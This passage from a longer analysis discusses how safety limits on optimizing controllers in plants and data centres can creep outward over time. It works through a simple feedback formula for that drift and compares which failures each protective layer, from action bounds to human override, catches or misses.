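Engineers can also widen a controller's safety margin at once. If they lower a temperature limit by two degrees, the program uses the new value at its next calculation. Safety campaigns among staff, by contrast, need constant pressure. However, the new limit does not restore worn battery cells, add the chillers that a company left out of a building, or make up for the practice that operators have missed.

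Rasmussen's model therefore fits the organization around an optimizing controller better than it fits the controller. Constrained optimization, as in the earlier machine example, already explains why a program runs at its limit, but not why people set the limit there, raised it or stopped checking it.

### When the limit can creep

Cook and Rasmussen describe how an accepted limit moves. People cross it a little, which the two call "flirting with the margin", and when nothing bad happens, they gradually come to treat the new position as normal. A painful, well-publicized accident moves the limit back in a single step, but it creeps outward again during a long quiet period.

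Automated systems can go through the same process. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) gives an airport example. To move aircraft off a runway faster in clear, dry weather, staff might leave an automated controller engaged for longer or accept larger deviations from its path. These changes break assumptions in the safety case, the written argument that the system is safe enough to use, but if traffic speeds up and no accident follows, nobody may think of them as violations. The paper treats the changes as an operational trade-off rather than an attempt to evade the rules.

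Researchers have turned Rasmussen's account into a system-dynamics model, which simulates how quantities build up and feed back on one another. When the simulated system is under pressure to perform better, the model reproduces the "flirting with the margin" that Rasmussen and others described. This confirms that the account is consistent, but it doesn't show how fast real limits move.

A much simpler calculation shows what such feedback implies for a controller. Suppose the controller always runs at its limit. After each quarter without an incident, managers raise the limit by u, and after a quarter with one they lower it by d. If p is the chance of an incident in a quarter, the limit stops moving on average when

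(1 − p)·u = p·d, so p = u / (u + d)

With u = 1 and d = 9, p is 10 percent. The formula doesn't include the quality of the controller. Suppose each quarter brings one large disturbance, drawn from a bell curve centered on zero, and an incident occurs when the disturbance exceeds the distance to harm. A new controller then cuts the spread of the disturbances from 4 to 2.

| | Old controller | New controller, limit free to creep | New controller, limit fixed |
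|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of disturbances | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Distance from limit to harm | 5.1 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| Chance of an incident each quarter | 10% | 10% | 0.5% |

The improvement lasts if the limit stays fixed, but if the limit can creep, managers gradually use the improvement to run closer to harm, until incidents are as frequent as before. This is the same trade as in "squeeze and shift", except that here nobody decides on the shift. Cook and Rasmussen expected something similar with hospital computer systems, where a creeping limit might offset the safety gains.

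The formula also shows why the definition of an incident matters. The plant settles at a certain rate of whichever event makes managers tighten the limit, whether they act after every trip or wait for an injury. A fixed limit protects people only while the point of harm stays where it was, so corrosion or a careless upgrade can still close the gap between the two.

Real limits do not always creep outward. ASHRAE's recommended maximum for ordinary servers has not changed since 2008, and PJM's operators have kept lowering line limits while the cost rose. In the model, this means a u close to or below zero. Cook and Rasmussen associate relatively fixed limits with "high reliability" organizations, which regulators often target, as they do airlines and nuclear plants in the United States.

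### Which failures each layer catches

Several layers can block or reverse a controller's action, and they protect against different failures.

| Layer | What it catches | What it misses | What it may share with the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds on actions | Commands outside a fixed range | Permitted commands with bad results | The list of limits |
| Predicted-state filter | Actions that a model expects to break a limit | Whatever the model gets wrong | Model, training data, sensors |
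| Local verification | Corrupted commands, some software faults | A wrong limit entered in both places | Limits, often sensors |
| Independent trip | A dangerous reading, whatever caused it | Slow wear, quantities it doesn't measure | Little, if it has its own sensor |
| Fallback control | Software failures, detected violations | Violations that no sensor registers | Sensors and equipment |
| Human override | Odd behavior that no rule covers | Fast events, problems absent from the screen | Sensors and displays |

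Bounds on actions are the only layer here that a program can enforce with certainty, but they don't guarantee the results of those actions. Luo and colleagues considered it impossible to guarantee limits on future readings, so they designed BCOOLER to stay within those limits if its prediction model is correct.

The controller also uses that model to find savings. Each of BCOOLER's networks is divided into parts called towers, and predictions in the same tower share internal layers. All the predictions are based on the same plant records. If those records give a misleading picture of a pump, for example, an action may look both more efficient and safer than it is. The filter is then least reliable for some of the actions the optimizer ranks highest.

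Local verification, such as the site check that Cooling Post describes at Google's data centers, is sometimes less independent than it sounds. It adds little when the checking program and the program it checks read the same faulty thermometer. Rasmussen makes the general point that no control system performs better than its measurements.

Shared parts can cancel most of the benefit of having two layers. Suppose a filter and a fallback each fail in 1 of every 100 dangerous situations. If their failures are independent, both fail in 1 of every 10,000. If they also depend on the same sensor, and it gives a false reading in 1 of every 500 such situations, the chance that both fail rises to about 1 in 480, which is 21 times higher. Adding a second sensor would greatly reduce that chance, while improving the filter would barely change it.

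An independent trip avoids this problem because it can measure the danger with its own instrument and act through its own switch or valve. But separate hardware can still share a maintenance error. The same test method may have left all the pressurizer safety valves described earlier set too high. Each trip also protects only one machine. In Germany's solar installations, Virginia's data centers and the Iberian blackout, devices that protected their owners' equipment worsened disturbances on the grid.

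Human override is the least predictable layer. ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI* describes people taking over if an action seems too risky. To do that, somebody has to notice the action, have a reason to distrust it and know what to do instead. The operators at Yokkaichi hesitated even though they were allowed to stop the controller. People can still catch problems that no designer listed, such as a humid building or a strange vibration, so the override is worth keeping even where it is slow.

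### The argument that better control reduces risk

Several sites apparently saved money through advanced control without moving closer to danger, including Big West's debutanizer, the server room in China and the two commercial buildings with colder tower water.

In each of these cases the old method was badly matched to the plant's condition, so there was waste to remove without giving up protection. That may be common, because operators who adjust a valve every 15 minutes, or a rule that ignores the weather, leave a lot of room for improvement. The refinery record doesn't contradict this view, since no major accident discussed earlier clearly traces back to a predictive controller.

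But several companies also used the improvement to run closer to a limit. Big West reduced the margin on its diesel's flash point, and BCOOLER raised the supply water to 45 °F. Rasmussen mentions radar and anti-lock car brakes as earlier examples of such adaptation. His argument for working near known boundaries supports running an optimizer at a limit that engineers have tested and can see, such as a wire's maximum temperature, but it applies much less to spare capacity that nobody measures.

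Cook and Rasmussen classify systems into three kinds. A stable low-risk system stays far from the accident boundary. A stable high-risk system runs near its accepted limit and avoids accidents by keeping its movements small. An unstable system makes sudden, large movements. A good optimizing controller often turns a plant with large movements and a wide margin into one with small movements and a narrow margin. This can reduce everyday risk, but it also makes safety depend on the movements staying small. A refinery loses that protection when operators switch the controller off during an upset.

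Judging from these cases, better control probably reduces the risk from disturbances that sensors can detect and the controller can correct. The evidence is much weaker that it reduces the risk from sensor errors, failed equipment and events outside the past data, because companies have published almost nothing about how their plants responded to these before and after the change.

Much of the missing information may already exist. In 2005, Cook and Rasmussen found little or no work on where a system was operating or how that position moved, but an optimizing controller has to measure this every few minutes. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), drawing on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, argues that migration toward risk is predictable and that organizations can detect it with leading indicators, measurements that change before an accident. A plant could track how often each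 limit is active, how far the plant runs from it on average, every change to the limit, and the spare capacity left if one machine fails.

The records must stay comparable when the equipment changes. In Krasnovsky's software tests, a monitor that ignored splits and replacements of components could make only 129 assessments, and it was wrong in 48 of them about whether a limit held. Monitors with updated records made 304 assessments, all correct. For a chiller plant, this would mean recording the date and size of every sensor recalibration, so that a two-degree correction is not mistaken for a two-degree change in water temperature.
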